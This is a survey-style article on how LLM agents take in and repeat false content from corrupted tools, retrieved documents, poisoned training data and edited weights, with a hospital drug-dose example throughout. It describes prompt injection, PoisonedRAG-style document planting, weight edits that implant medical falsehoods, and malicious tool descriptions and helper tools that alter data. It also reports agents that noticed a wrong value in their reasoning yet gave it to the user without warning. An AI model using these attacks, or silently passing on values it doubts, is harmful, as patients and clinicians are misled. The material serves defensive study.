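# Corrupted Tools and Misinformation in LLM Agents

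## How agents get facts from tools

A large language model (LLM) can answer many questions using only what it learned in training, which is held in numbers called weights. This stored knowledge, which researchers call parametric knowledge, stops where the training data ends, covers rare subjects poorly and is a poor basis for exact arithmetic. Developers therefore connect models to tools such as search engines, guideline databases, calculators and programs that run code. An LLM agent is a language model that can call tools, read what they return and decide what to do next. For example, it may search, search again with a better query and run a calculation before it answers.

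If a tool gives an agent a false statement, the agent may repeat it to a user who never saw the tool's output and cannot check it. Researchers who study corrupted tools measure how often this happens and what prevents it, and much of their material comes from medicine.

In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) defined agents by the design of the whole system. They included systems that called outside databases as they worked or let one step's output shape the next, and excluded general-purpose models that only answered medical questions.

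### One call, step by step

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an agent for the starting dose of a drug in a patient with poor kidney function. The drug is hypothetical, and its correct dose is 5 mg twice a day.

The agent starts with a list of tools, each with a tool description that explains what the tool does and when to call it. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) built a cancer-treatment agent on GPT-4 and gave it a short description of each tool and its required inputs in JSON, a common format for structured data. Many systems now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Under MCP, a server, the program that offers the tools, sends each tool's name and description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The pharmacist's agent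 finds a web search, a calculator and a guideline database described as providing current dosing recommendations. It picks the database because the description fits the question, and it has no other evidence on the list of whether the database is any good.

Next the model writes a query with the drug's name and the patient's kidney function. Ahn (2026) explains in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* that the model typically emits a structured request, and a surrounding program called the harness runs it and inserts the result into the model's context, the text the model reads before writing anything further. Ferber and colleagues' agent consulted OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and their treatments, in this way. It sent the gene, the kind of change and the specific mutation, and received a structured record of approved and investigational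 drugs with the strength of evidence for each.

A tool return is the content that a tool sends back after a call, and it is how the false dose reaches the model. Suppose the record in the guideline database lists 50 mg, ten times the correct dose. The harness places the record in the context next to the pharmacist's question, and the model accurately reports that the database recommends 50 mg twice a day.

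The automatic checks in the loop mainly catch failed calls and badly structured results. MCP has an error marker for calls that fail, for instance because the database is offline or the query contains a badly formed date. A server may also publish an output schema, which the receiving program can use to check a result's structure. A dose field passes if it holds a number and a unit, even if the dose is wrong. A developer could add an upper limit to the schema, but only if they already knew the right limit for that drug. The draft specification includes advice to validate results before the model sees them, but it doesn't include a way to establish that a well-formed dose is correct.

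The only remaining check is the model, which could compare 50 mg with its stored knowledge. This might work for a very common drug, but the model has little to compare with when the drug is rare or the recommendation is newer than its training data, which is when a database is most worth calling. Even a model that notices the problem may not report it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that some agents questioned a tool's result in their written reasoning, even mentioned the correct value, and then gave the user the false one without a warning. Across 14 models, agents repeated plausible false content from web search in 68.0% of the runs in which they received it.

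Agents sometimes report a contradiction when their context contains both sides of it. In two of Ferber and colleagues' test cases, the mutations in the patient's file did not match the agent's tool results, and the agent pointed this out and recommended further genetic testing. The pharmacist's question contains no second figure that could contradict the first.

### Retrieved passages and reports from other models

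Agents get much of what they read through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from documents fetched from a collection and placed in its prompt. Ferber and colleagues gathered roughly 6,800 medical documents, cut them into short overlapping segments and converted each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Their agent broke each case into as many as 12 narrower questions. For each question, the system fetched the 40 nearest segments, a second model reordered them by relevance, and the system passed the top ten to the agent's model. The agent could choose whether to use its other tools, but the researchers required retrieval on every run.

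This kind of closeness measures what a passage is about, not whether it is true. In an example from Ferber and colleagues, a question about which drug is approved for a type of lung cancer can be very close to a sentence stating that a certain drug is *not* approved for it. They added the reordering step to rank such passages lower. A passage that answers the pharmacist's question directly but gives the wrong number would presumably score well at both stages.

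An agent can also call another language model as a tool. This sub-agent does part of the task and sends back a report. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each document without the document itself, so the calling agent could not check any claim against the original text. Ferber and colleagues' agent could similarly ask a vision model to write reports on CT and MRI scans. Some of those reports contained omissions and mistakes even though nobody had tampered with anything, but the researchers judged that the reports could still guide the agent's decisions.

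### False content, injected instructions and ordinary faults

A corrupted return is one that looks normal but contains false content because of an attack or a fault. The 50 mg record is an example of false-content corruption, in which the return contains a false statement but no instruction to the agent.

Prompt injection works differently. It consists of instructions hidden in content that the agent reads, meant to make the agent act on them. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes how an agent can carry out such instructions once retrieved content brings them into its context, and how one malicious page can affect further agents that rely on the first one's summaries. Imagine that the pharmacist's agent opens a web page about the drug, and that the page contains a command, invisible to human visitors, to send the patient's details to an outside address. If the attack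 works, the agent does something that nobody asked it to do. With the 50 mg record the agent does precisely what the pharmacist asked, which is to look up the dose and report it. A filter that scans returns for commands has a chance of catching the web page and finds nothing to catch in the record. (A hidden command to report a false dose would count as prompt injection, since it works through an instruction.)

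Attackers can also plant falsehoods in a model's stored knowledge by altering its weights or training data, but they don't need that access to attack through tools. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define an adversary who can influence or modify what tools return, for example by manipulating search rankings or planting documents in a knowledge base, but who cannot touch the agent's weights, internal state or standing instructions. To test agents against this adversary, they built POTEMKIN, a program that intercepts what tools return and changes it before it reaches the agent. The agent receives the altered content through the usual channel and in the usual form.

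Ordinary faults produce the same kind of return. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) reports an audit that found more than 20 errors in the calculators behind MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation. The errors included wrong coefficients in formulas for kidney function and the severity of liver disease. Some typing errors silently set a component of a risk score to zero, and a score with a missing component often still looks believable.

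Building tools automatically introduces its own faults. *AgentMD* turned published medical abstracts into more than 2,000 risk calculators and checked a sample of 100, which passed 91.6% of their unit tests. The most common cause of faulty computing logic was the lack of working code, which is easier to spot than a wrong coefficient. Converting documents can also introduce errors. Ferber and colleagues had to remove tables, where guidelines often print doses, because their software had garbled them while extracting text from PDFs.

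An agent cannot tell an attack from a fault when both produce the same tool result. An intruder may have changed a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, a clerk may have mistyped it, or a converter may have dropped the decimal point from "5.0 mg". In each case the model receives the same characters, so it has the same probabilities for what it writes next, and a tester can use one altered result to represent both attacks and faults. Evidence of the cause is in access logs and version histories outside the model's context. The risks of attacks and faults still need separate estimates, because an attacker can choose the drug, the moment and the most believable wrong number, while nobody chooses these things in a fault.

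### What tools add, and what deference costs

Despite these hazards, tools can give agents facts that are missing or outdated in a model's stored knowledge. Xu and colleagues describe healthcare as a knowledge-intensive domain in which clinicians combine patient records, imaging, genomic data and the research literature. A model's weights don't contain a new patient's scans, and treatment guidelines change after training. Ferber and colleagues point out that a hospital can update a tool-based system by replacing documents in its database, while a model that relied on stored knowledge would need retraining.

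For their own evaluation, they wrote 20 fictional patient cases, mostly gastrointestinal cancers, and listed 109 treatments, diagnostic steps and other statements that an oncologist would expect in a good answer. They ran each case once. GPT-4 supplied 30.3% of the expected statements on its own and 87.2% with tools and retrieval. These figures measure completeness, although the abstract calls it accuracy. Part of the gap reflects access to the patient's data, since GPT-4 without tools sometimes replied that it could not solve the case because it could not measure a tumour on a scan. Four clinicians also assessed the correctness of 245 statements from the full agent and found 223 correct, 16 incorrect and 6 potentially harmful.

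Tools are easier to compare on calculation tasks, because each task has a definite answer. Ahn reports an evaluation by Goodell and colleagues in which purpose-built clinical calculators cut the rate of incorrect responses from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based agents, and from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA, Meta's family of open models. Retrieval alone and a general code interpreter alone did less well than the calculators.

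Both results come from older models; Ferber and colleagues, for example, used a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. More recent evidence on the size of the benefit is mixed. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that current agent designs brought only modest improvements while using more than ten times as much text and taking more than twice as long. Dennstädt's article *Medicine*, for the German technology outlet heise, describes a study in which general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed two specialised clinical systems, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Outside help seems to have remained most useful for calculation. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, adding the relevant formula and scoring rules to the prompt raised the score of one newer model, GLM-4.7, from 36% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 problems. The model was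 evidently far better at applying the rules than at recalling them, and it would have applied a wrong coefficient in the same way.

An agent that defers to outside sources invents less but is easier to mislead, which Zhan and colleagues call the Grounding Paradox. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, measured both effects in one experiment, again on older models. They kept the agent's instructions and available actions fixed and changed only the search results. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, GPT-4o's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100, was 65.8 with faithful results, 52.7 when the tool withheld all evidence, and 2.8 when every search returned the wrong paragraphs. Those paragraphs were mostly irrelevant rather than false, so the drop to 2.8 shows dependence on search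 results more than belief in any particular falsehood.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much corruption would cancel the tool's benefit. If a share *c* of questions gets only misleading returns, the expected score is 65.8(1 − *c*) + 2.8*c*, which falls to the no-evidence score of 52.7 when *c* is about 21%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that scored 44.8 with uncorrupted returns, 22.3 with no evidence and 4.7 with misleading returns, the threshold is about 56%. The threshold is higher because the smaller model gains more from the tool and has less stored knowledge to lose by trusting it.

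Persistent corruption is the severe case. When only the early search results were misleading and later searches could return faithful evidence, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1. An agent that looks up a dose once and then answers can't recover this way. The calculation also treats missing and wrong answers as equally bad, although in a hospital a wrong answer can be more harmful. A pharmacist who gets no dose will look elsewhere, but may not do so if the agent gives 50 mg and names a guideline as the source.

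## Earlier demonstrations with medical models and faulty tools

Before researchers corrupted the tools of whole agents, they studied corrupted models and faulty inputs separately. Some planted falsehoods in medical models by changing their weights or training data. Others left the models unchanged and gave them broken calculators, planted documents or altered passages. Most of this work dates from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. In most of the experiments, the model answered a single question and could not search again.

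### Changing single facts in a model's weights

Hospitals have a reason to prefer open models that run on their own machines, because patient data then stays inside the hospital. They would typically download a model from a public repository and train it further for medical use, and some would upload the result for others. Someone along that chain could alter the model before passing it on. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) showed that changing about 1.1% of a model's weights is enough to replace a chosen medical fact with a false one.

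The attack relies on how language models seem to store facts. Each layer contains a small network with two weight matrices, which works somewhat like a lookup table. The first matrix turns the subject of a sentence, such as insulin, into a list of numbers called a key, *k*. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into another list called a value, *v* = *Wk*, which steers the model towards a fact about the subject, such as that insulin treats high blood sugar. Han and colleagues computed a different value, *v*′, that steered the model towards a false completion, then adjusted *W* in a single layer so that the insulin key produced *v*′.

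This adjustment barely affects unrelated facts. For any other key, the output shifts by *s*(*v*′ − *v*), where *s* depends on how much that key overlaps with the insulin key. The overlap is 1 for the insulin key and should be close to 0 for an unrelated subject.

Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 biomedical facts and four open models with 6 to 8 billion weights. GPT-4o generated the test prompts, and a doctor who checked 50 entries judged 47 consistent with the intended false statement. After the edits, the models were less likely to complete a sentence correctly and much more likely to complete it with the chosen falsehood, even when the researchers rephrased the prompts. The falsehoods also carried over to new contexts. After an edit linked nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, to high blood sugar, GPT-J described it as a treatment for high blood sugar in answers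 to several questions.

In a separate test, the researchers inserted 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam. The altered Llama-3 8B gave a different answer from the original model 36.0% of the time. Some of the original answers were presumably wrong, so the share of newly wrong answers must be lower.

The models' perplexity, which measures how well they predict ordinary text, did not change, so their general performance looked normal. But perplexity is an average over a large amount of text, and a few false sentences about one drug would hardly change it. The edits also had some spillover effects. After an edit that presented aspirin as a cancer treatment, the model used words such as "gene" and "chemotherapy" more often.

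Han and colleagues suggested comparing hashes to detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, so the hash of a model file changes if anyone alters the weights. They had not validated this method in large deployments or tried the attack on models with more than 10 billion weights.

Other researchers have looked at the same supply chain. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that clinical researchers often share and reuse model weights because training from scratch is expensive. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* extends the concern to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use.

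### Poisoning the training data

An attacker who cannot reach a model's weights can still publish web pages that a developer may later collect as training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues studied this risk in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), which examined The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Most of its medical content came from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, which outsiders cannot easily change. But a significant part came from Common Crawl, a copy of the open web, where nobody verifies what people post.

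The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles, at a cost of less than $100 for 50,000. They then trained their own models, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights, on data containing different shares of these articles. (A summary from NYU Langone, the lead researchers' institution, lists GPT-4 and Llama 2 as the poisoned models, but the study's supplement describes only the team's own models.) Reviewers judged whether hundreds of the models' answers could cause harm.

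The smallest share that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the training tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. This was one million tokens out of 100 billion, or only about 2,000 articles, all about vaccines. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the result as a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The quote doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points, which makes a large difference when harmful answers are rare. TechSpot adds that more than 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this level, and that poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical topics that the researchers had not targeted.

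Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The team used general language tests and several sets of medical questions, including MedQA, which draws on professional board exams, and PubMedQA, which covers research abstracts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the poisoned models scored as well as before. One likely reason is that models taking these medical tests choose from a short list of answers on a broad range of subjects, whereas the harm appeared in free text about particular ones. The models were also very small by current standards, so they may have scored close to guessing on board-exam questions and had little performance to lose.

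Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on the poisoned models. They instructed a model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts through RAG, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful answers. The team called the tests rudimentary. Its models also had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text, so the remedies may work better on a modern assistant.

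### Screening answers against a knowledge graph

The team had more success with a check on the model's output. The check compares each medical claim with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as subject, relationship and object, such as "aspirin – may treat – headache". The graph came from BIOS, which other researchers had compiled automatically from PubMed articles. After the team removed synonyms, the graph had 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships between them.

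The screen first uses GPT-4 to extract each claim in the answer as a triplet in the same form. An embedding model then matches the parts of the triplet to the closest terms in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains the matched triplet, the claim passes. Otherwise the screen flags it as potentially harmful. Negative claims need an extra step, because the graph lists what drugs treat but not what they don't. For the claim that aspirin does not treat a haemorrhagic stroke, the screen looks up the positive version, fails to find it, and reverses the result.

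The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages in the team's test, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were in fact harmful. (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives 81.3% for the second figure, but only 80.3% agrees with the combined score of 85.7% that both sources report.)

These figures overstate how well the screen would work in a hospital. The supplement also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%, and the three numbers together imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of passages were harmful, as might be true of a reasonably good model, about 8% of the screen's flags would be correct, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore them.

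The graph also limits what the screen can check. The relationships listed in the supplement include treatments, causes, diagnoses, side effects and contraindications, but not doses. If an agent told the pharmacist to give 50 mg instead of 5 mg, the screen would probably have nothing to compare the dose with.

### A calculator that returns wrong answers

Other researchers tested intact models with faulty tools. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations. In every prompt, they included a calculator's result and told the model to refer to it. In the broken condition, they changed one digit of the result, its magnitude or its sign. They called these errors silent because there was no error message.

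The models often copied the calculator's wrong answer, sometimes with an invented justification. Their accuracy fell as much as 47% below what they achieved without a calculator, so some models gave wrong answers to problems they could solve on their own. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 coped well only when the calculator's answer had the wrong sign.

A warning that the tool could make mistakes helped the weaker models most. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, from 60% to 84% for Cohere's Command-R+, and from 86% to 89% for GPT-4.

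Sun and colleagues then gave the models the easier task of accepting or rejecting the calculator's result. Half of the 600 results were now correct. GPT-4 made the right decision in at least 91% of cases under every prompt, and models could often spot a wrong result even when they failed to produce the right one. However, when warned, the smaller models also rejected many correct results. A test with only broken tools would not reveal this, because a model that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

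The models rejected wrong results more often when the characters differed more from those in the correct answer. The numerical size of the error mattered much less. This is worrying for drug doses, since changing 5 to 50 adds only one character. The models also missed more errors when the correct answer was above one million, or when they could not solve the problem themselves.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows household instructions. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to judge the outputs of two tools with naturally occurring errors, one that identified objects in images and one that planned the robot's next movement. With the best prompts, the models reached F1 scores of 60 to 69, where F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged outputs that were actually wrong. The models were much worse at judging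 these tools than at checking sums.

Several groups have since built on this work. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, credits Sun and colleagues with its criterion for a silent error, which is an output with a valid form but a wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports that the PALADIN project trained agents to recover from failed tool calls and raised their recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. Silent errors have proved harder to recover from. In the ToolMaze project, recovery fell most when tools failed without a signal, and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found the same pattern in its own experiments.

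Automatic monitoring has a similar weakness. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a detector tested on faults copied from real incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 in which the corruption was inside plausible text. About two thirds of the runs in which a corrupted value spread still passed the task-completion check, so the success rate alone would have missed most of them.

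### Planted documents

Unlike a calculator, which gives every user the same kind of result, a document collection can be false on one subject and accurate on all others. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) exploits this to attack RAG systems. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then adds a few documents to the collection to try to make the system give that answer. In the harder version of the attack, the attacker cannot read the collection, query the model or inspect the retriever, which is the component that selects documents.

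A planted document works only if the retriever ranks it among the closest matches to the question and the model gives the false answer after reading it. These goals can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question would match it very closely but contain no false answer, while a persuasive false statement might rank too low to be read. Zou and colleagues therefore designed their documents to meet both conditions.

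With five documents per question planted among 2,681,468 genuine texts, the attack produced the chosen answer for 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Five other attacks tested for comparison each succeeded on fewer than 70%.

The 97% combines two rates that later studies separate. The delivery rate is the share of runs in which false content reaches the model, and the adoption rate is the share of those runs in which the model repeats it. If a false answer requires both, the success rate is

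delivery rate × adoption rate.

Neither rate can exceed 100%, so each must have been at least 97%. For a weaker attack, the same calculation could not show whether the retriever or the model had stopped it.

How an attacker could add documents to a collection depends on the collection's sources. Zou and colleagues mention editing Wikipedia, setting up fake news sites and using insiders with access to a company's files. They cite an estimate that attackers could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Alber and colleagues classed Wikipedia among the stable parts of The Pile because volunteers moderate it, but warned that vandalism of less popular articles might go unnoticed. A collection of guidelines that a hospital selects itself is a harder target than these public sources, at least for outsiders.

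Later attacks need less access. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attacker is limited to planting one document per question and still outperforms earlier methods. Zou and colleagues found that paraphrasing the input and looking for unnatural text were not enough to defend against poisoning. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial models don't usually give customers.

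### Wrong documents and correct stored knowledge

PoisonedRAG shows that planted documents can mislead a model, but not whether the model would have answered correctly without them. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured this by asking six models 1,294 questions, first without a document and then with one that contained either the correct answer or an altered one. The questions covered drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places.

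The 249 dose questions came from UpToDate, a reference site that many clinicians use. The researchers multiplied each correct dose by ten factors, from 0.1 to 10, which let them compare subtle errors with absurd ones.

On questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without a tool, it adopted the document's wrong answer in 60.8% of cases. This override rate was 62.6% for GPT-3.5 and 31.3% for Claude Opus, the lowest of the six models. These rates cover all six subjects together, not drug doses alone.

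Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o. This is half of 60.8%, and the ratio is the same for the other models. The lower figure apparently counts all conflicts between model and document, including those in which the document was right, so it does not contradict the higher one. The 60.8% is the better figure for comparing ClashEval with later tests of corrupted tools.

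Models were less likely to accept a value the further it was from their own answer. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. So the tenfold error in the pharmacist's case may be easier to catch than a dose that is 50% too high. In arithmetic, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that numerical distance mattered little, perhaps because a model can have a rough idea of a normal dose but not of the product of three large numbers.

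The higher the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, the less often it followed the document. Wu and colleagues also used confidence to choose between answers. They compared how confident the model was with and without the document, relative to its usual confidence in each situation, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This simple correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but GPT-4o now kept its own wrong answer, despite a correct document, in 8.5% of all conflicts instead of 2.1%.

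GPT-4o answered 86.3% of the dose questions correctly when it had the right document and 57.8% without a document. For more than four in ten questions, it therefore had no correct answer of its own to compare with a false one.

GPT-4o followed the altered document in 58.2% of cases when it was the only document, and in 38.3% when four others were added. Adding documents would presumably help less if an attacker had written several of the five, as in PoisonedRAG.

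The models in these experiments deferred partly because of their instructions. ClashEval's standard prompt told the model to use the retrieved text to answer, and Sun and colleagues told theirs to refer to the calculator. When Wu and colleagues invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement, it followed the documents less often. The models also had no second source to consult. Later tests, including those of medical agents, use systems that can call a tool again or try another one.

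### Tracing a false answer to its source

These studies cover falsehoods in four places: a model's weights, its training data, a document collection and a live tool. Falsehoods in the training data also end up in the weights, but they have a separate row in the table because the evidence and the remedy are different.

| Where the falsehood sits | Access an attacker needs | How long it lasts | Who is affected | How to find it | How to remove it |
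|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Permission to change the model file, or a way to pass off an altered copy as genuine | Until someone replaces the file | Users of that copy and of models built on it | Compare the file's hash with the original; question the model without tools | Restore a verified copy |
| Training data | The ability to publish text that developers collect | For the life of the model, and in later models trained on the same data | Users of every model trained on the data | Check answers against trusted facts; search the training data | Clean the data and retrain, or change models |
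| Document collection | The ability to add or edit a document | Until someone deletes the document and updates the search index | Users whose questions retrieve it | Read the retrieved passages and check their origin | Delete or correct the document and any copies |
| Live tool | Control of the tool, its data or the connection to it | From a single call to as long as the fault remains | Users whose agents call the tool during that time | Compare saved returns with an independent source | Repair or disconnect the tool, then correct earlier answers |

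Suppose the agent told the pharmacist to give 50 mg, and a reviewer investigates the next day. The reviewer should start with the saved record of what the tools returned, because the live tool may have changed overnight. If nobody saved the output, the reviewer can only repeat the call, and a correct result the second time would not show that the first one was correct.

If the guideline database returned 50 mg, the model did not invent the figure, but the database may still be accurate. Sun and colleagues say a tool's output is correct only if the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool works. The reviewer should therefore check whether the agent searched for the right drug and included the patient's kidney function before blaming the database. If the query was right, the database's version history may show when the entry changed and who changed it.

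The error may also have arisen between the database and the agent. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of scientific tools, examines the whole chain, including the wrapper, the software that translates between the agent and the tool's interface. A wrapper that drops a decimal point would produce a false dose from a correct record. To find such a fault, the reviewer needs provenance, a record of where the content came from and whether anything changed it on the way. For a RAG passage, the record should lead to the original document and its edit history. For a report by another model, it should lead to the sources that model read.

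If the database correctly returned 5 mg but the agent gave a different dose, the error probably came from the model. Models can make this kind of error without any attack. In ClashEval, when GPT-4o's own answer was wrong and the document it was given was right, it followed the document in 90.3% of cases, kept its own answer in 4.1% and gave a third answer in 5.6%.

The reviewer can then ask the model for the dose several times, without tools and in different words. If the model keeps answering 50 mg, that suggests a falsehood in its stored knowledge, since the edits by Han and colleagues survived rephrasing. A figure that appears only once is more likely to be a random mistake.

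Comparing hashes can narrow this down further. If the hospital's copy doesn't match the published model, someone has changed it, although the hospital's own fine-tuning would also cause a mismatch. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the file since its release, but the falsehood could still have entered the published weights through poisoned training data. A reviewer who can't search that data may never be able to tell poisoning from an ordinary error that the model learned or made up.

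The same falsehood can also reach a model through both its training data and its tools. A developer may collect a false web page for training, and a search tool may return the same page a year later. Deleting the page would stop the search tool from returning it but would not change the model. The reviewer should therefore question the model without tools even after finding 50 mg in a tool's output.

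## Finding the points where a tool can be corrupted

Before testing an agent, a tester should work out who could change what each of its tools returns. Anyone can publish a web page that a search tool may find, but few people can edit a hospital's patient records. An exposure map lists an agent's tools, the ways each could deliver false content, and the harm that would follow. It helps testers start with the tools that matter most, which may not be the easiest to alter in a laboratory.

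### A formal threat model

A threat model states what an adversary can and cannot do. Zhan and colleagues give one in mathematical form. They treat the agent as a function *A* that takes a question *q* and an environment *e*, which consists of everything the tools would return, and produces an answer *A*(*q*, *e*). The adversary applies a transformation τ to the environment, and the attack works if

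*A*(*q*, τ(*e*)) ≠ *A*(*q*, *e*).

In the pharmacist's case, *q* is the question about the starting dose, *e* includes the database record of 5 mg, and τ changes 5 to 50. The adversary cannot change *A*, which includes the model's weights and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Zhan and colleagues call this adversary a "Man-in-the-Tool", after man-in-the-middle attacks in network security, in which someone secretly intercepts and alters messages between two parties.

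The formula counts any change in the answer as a success for the attacker. If the agent replied that the database lists 50 mg but that this looks ten times too high, the formula would count that as a success, even though the reply warns the pharmacist. In their experiments, Zhan and colleagues used a stricter measure that counted only wrong verdicts and left out runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict.

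In the model, the agent also has no second source to consult, whereas a real agent may have several tools, only one of which an attacker controls. The model covers only what tools return, but an agent reads tool descriptions before it calls any tool, so a map has to include those descriptions separately.

Zhan and colleagues also rank deployments by how feasible such attacks are. They rate the risk highest for agents that can discover third-party tools through the tools' descriptions, and for RAG systems that accept documents from users. They rate web search as a moderate risk because an attacker has to influence the search rankings. The risk is lower for isolated agents that can only call a fixed set of interfaces. The ranking is a judgement based on the access an attacker would need and does not use counts of real attacks.

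### The source, the provider and the channel

The source behind a tool is the content it looks up. Anyone who can publish a web page controls a small part of the source for web search, but the page must rank well for the right question. The publisher's editors, hospital staff with editing rights, and anyone who steals their passwords can change a guideline database. In both cases, the corrupted content reaches the agent as an ordinary search result or record.

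An attacker doesn't need to control most of what the agent reads. PoisonedRAG needed only five planted documents per question. In fact-checking tests by Zhan and colleagues, five older models gave wrong verdicts in 7.9% of runs with clean passages and 40.2% when one passage in ten was false. With five in ten false, the figure rose only to 57.9%.

Agents may also trust a source because of the site that hosts it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, tested this with a fake shop that asked for credit card details. Anthropic's Computer Use agent gave the shop the test details in 10 out of 10 trials when it arrived through a Reddit post, and in none of 10 when the researchers sent it there directly. The attack was a prompt injection, so the result doesn't show that the agent would believe a false fact on Reddit. But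 it is a good reason to list everyone who can post on a trusted platform, as well as the company that owns the platform.

Some agents also keep notes between sessions, which act as another source. Li, Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant misleading information in this memory through repeated interactions. An agent that saved a false dose on Monday could retrieve it on Friday, after the database record has been corrected.

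The second place to look is the tool's code and the organisation that provides it. A developer or hosting company can change what the tool returns, and so can an intruder who takes over their accounts. Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider can update an interface secretly, so a tool that was reliable when a hospital tested it may later return false data. The tool's name and output format can stay the same, leaving the agent with no sign of the change. Programming mistakes, such as the wrong coefficients in the MedCalc-Bench calculators, can also make a tool return false results.

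Vetting of public tools is often weak. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2026) reports that community members contribute many of the tools in public repositories and that the review guidelines aren't designed to catch security threats. Some platforms, including Hugging Face, let developers publish tools without any review. Developers also often import tools in bundles, so an agent may have tools that nobody specifically chose.

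The channel is everything between the tool and the model, including the network connection, the wrapper and any gateway that forwards requests. The people who run these components could alter what the tool returns. An outsider would have to break into one of them or get around the connection's encryption. POTEMKIN alters returns in the channel, but Zhan and colleagues installed it themselves, so their results show how agents respond to altered returns but not how easily an outsider could get into the channel.

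### Descriptions that steer the agent

A tool's description can determine which tool an agent uses to look up a drug dose, even if the description itself contains no doses. The tool's developer usually writes the description, so an attacker only needs to get a tool onto the agent's list and describe it in a way that makes it look better for the job than the others.

Li, Cui and colleagues gave an agent two search tools, Google Search and a malicious one whose description advertised fast responses. The agent, which used the Qwen2.5 model, chose the malicious tool for all 30 test questions. The researchers then automated the process by having a language model write descriptions for rivals to 18 real search, speech and web browsing tools, emphasising qualities such as efficiency. Across four models, agents chose the rival more than half the time in most cases.

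Part of this effect came from the order of the list, since Llama 3.1 tended to call whichever tool came first. The agent also kept choosing some of the original tools. With GPT-4o-mini, it never chose the rival to You Search, probably because the original description already had the qualities that made the model more likely to choose a tool.

A description can also change after installation. Some toolkits load their descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts, so a reviewer who approved the original text would have to check it again. Strong wording is a poor warning sign, because descriptions of legitimate tools also include instructions to always use the tool.

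### One tool polluting another's data

A malicious tool can do damage even if the agent never relies on it for facts. In the attack that Li, Cui and colleagues studied, the malicious tool is presented as a way to support a legitimate tool, for instance by preparing its input or checking its output. The agent calls the malicious tool just before or after the legitimate one and passes it the data, which the malicious tool can then change.

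One helper tool was described as converting company names into stock symbols for a financial news tool. GPT-4o-mini could already supply the symbols, but the agent called the helper anyway. In another test, the agent was looking up Netflix's share price and a helper replaced the symbol with Nike's, so the legitimate tool worked properly but received the wrong company. A third helper, which ran after a financial data tool, was described as checking the data for consistency but raised the share price by 10%.

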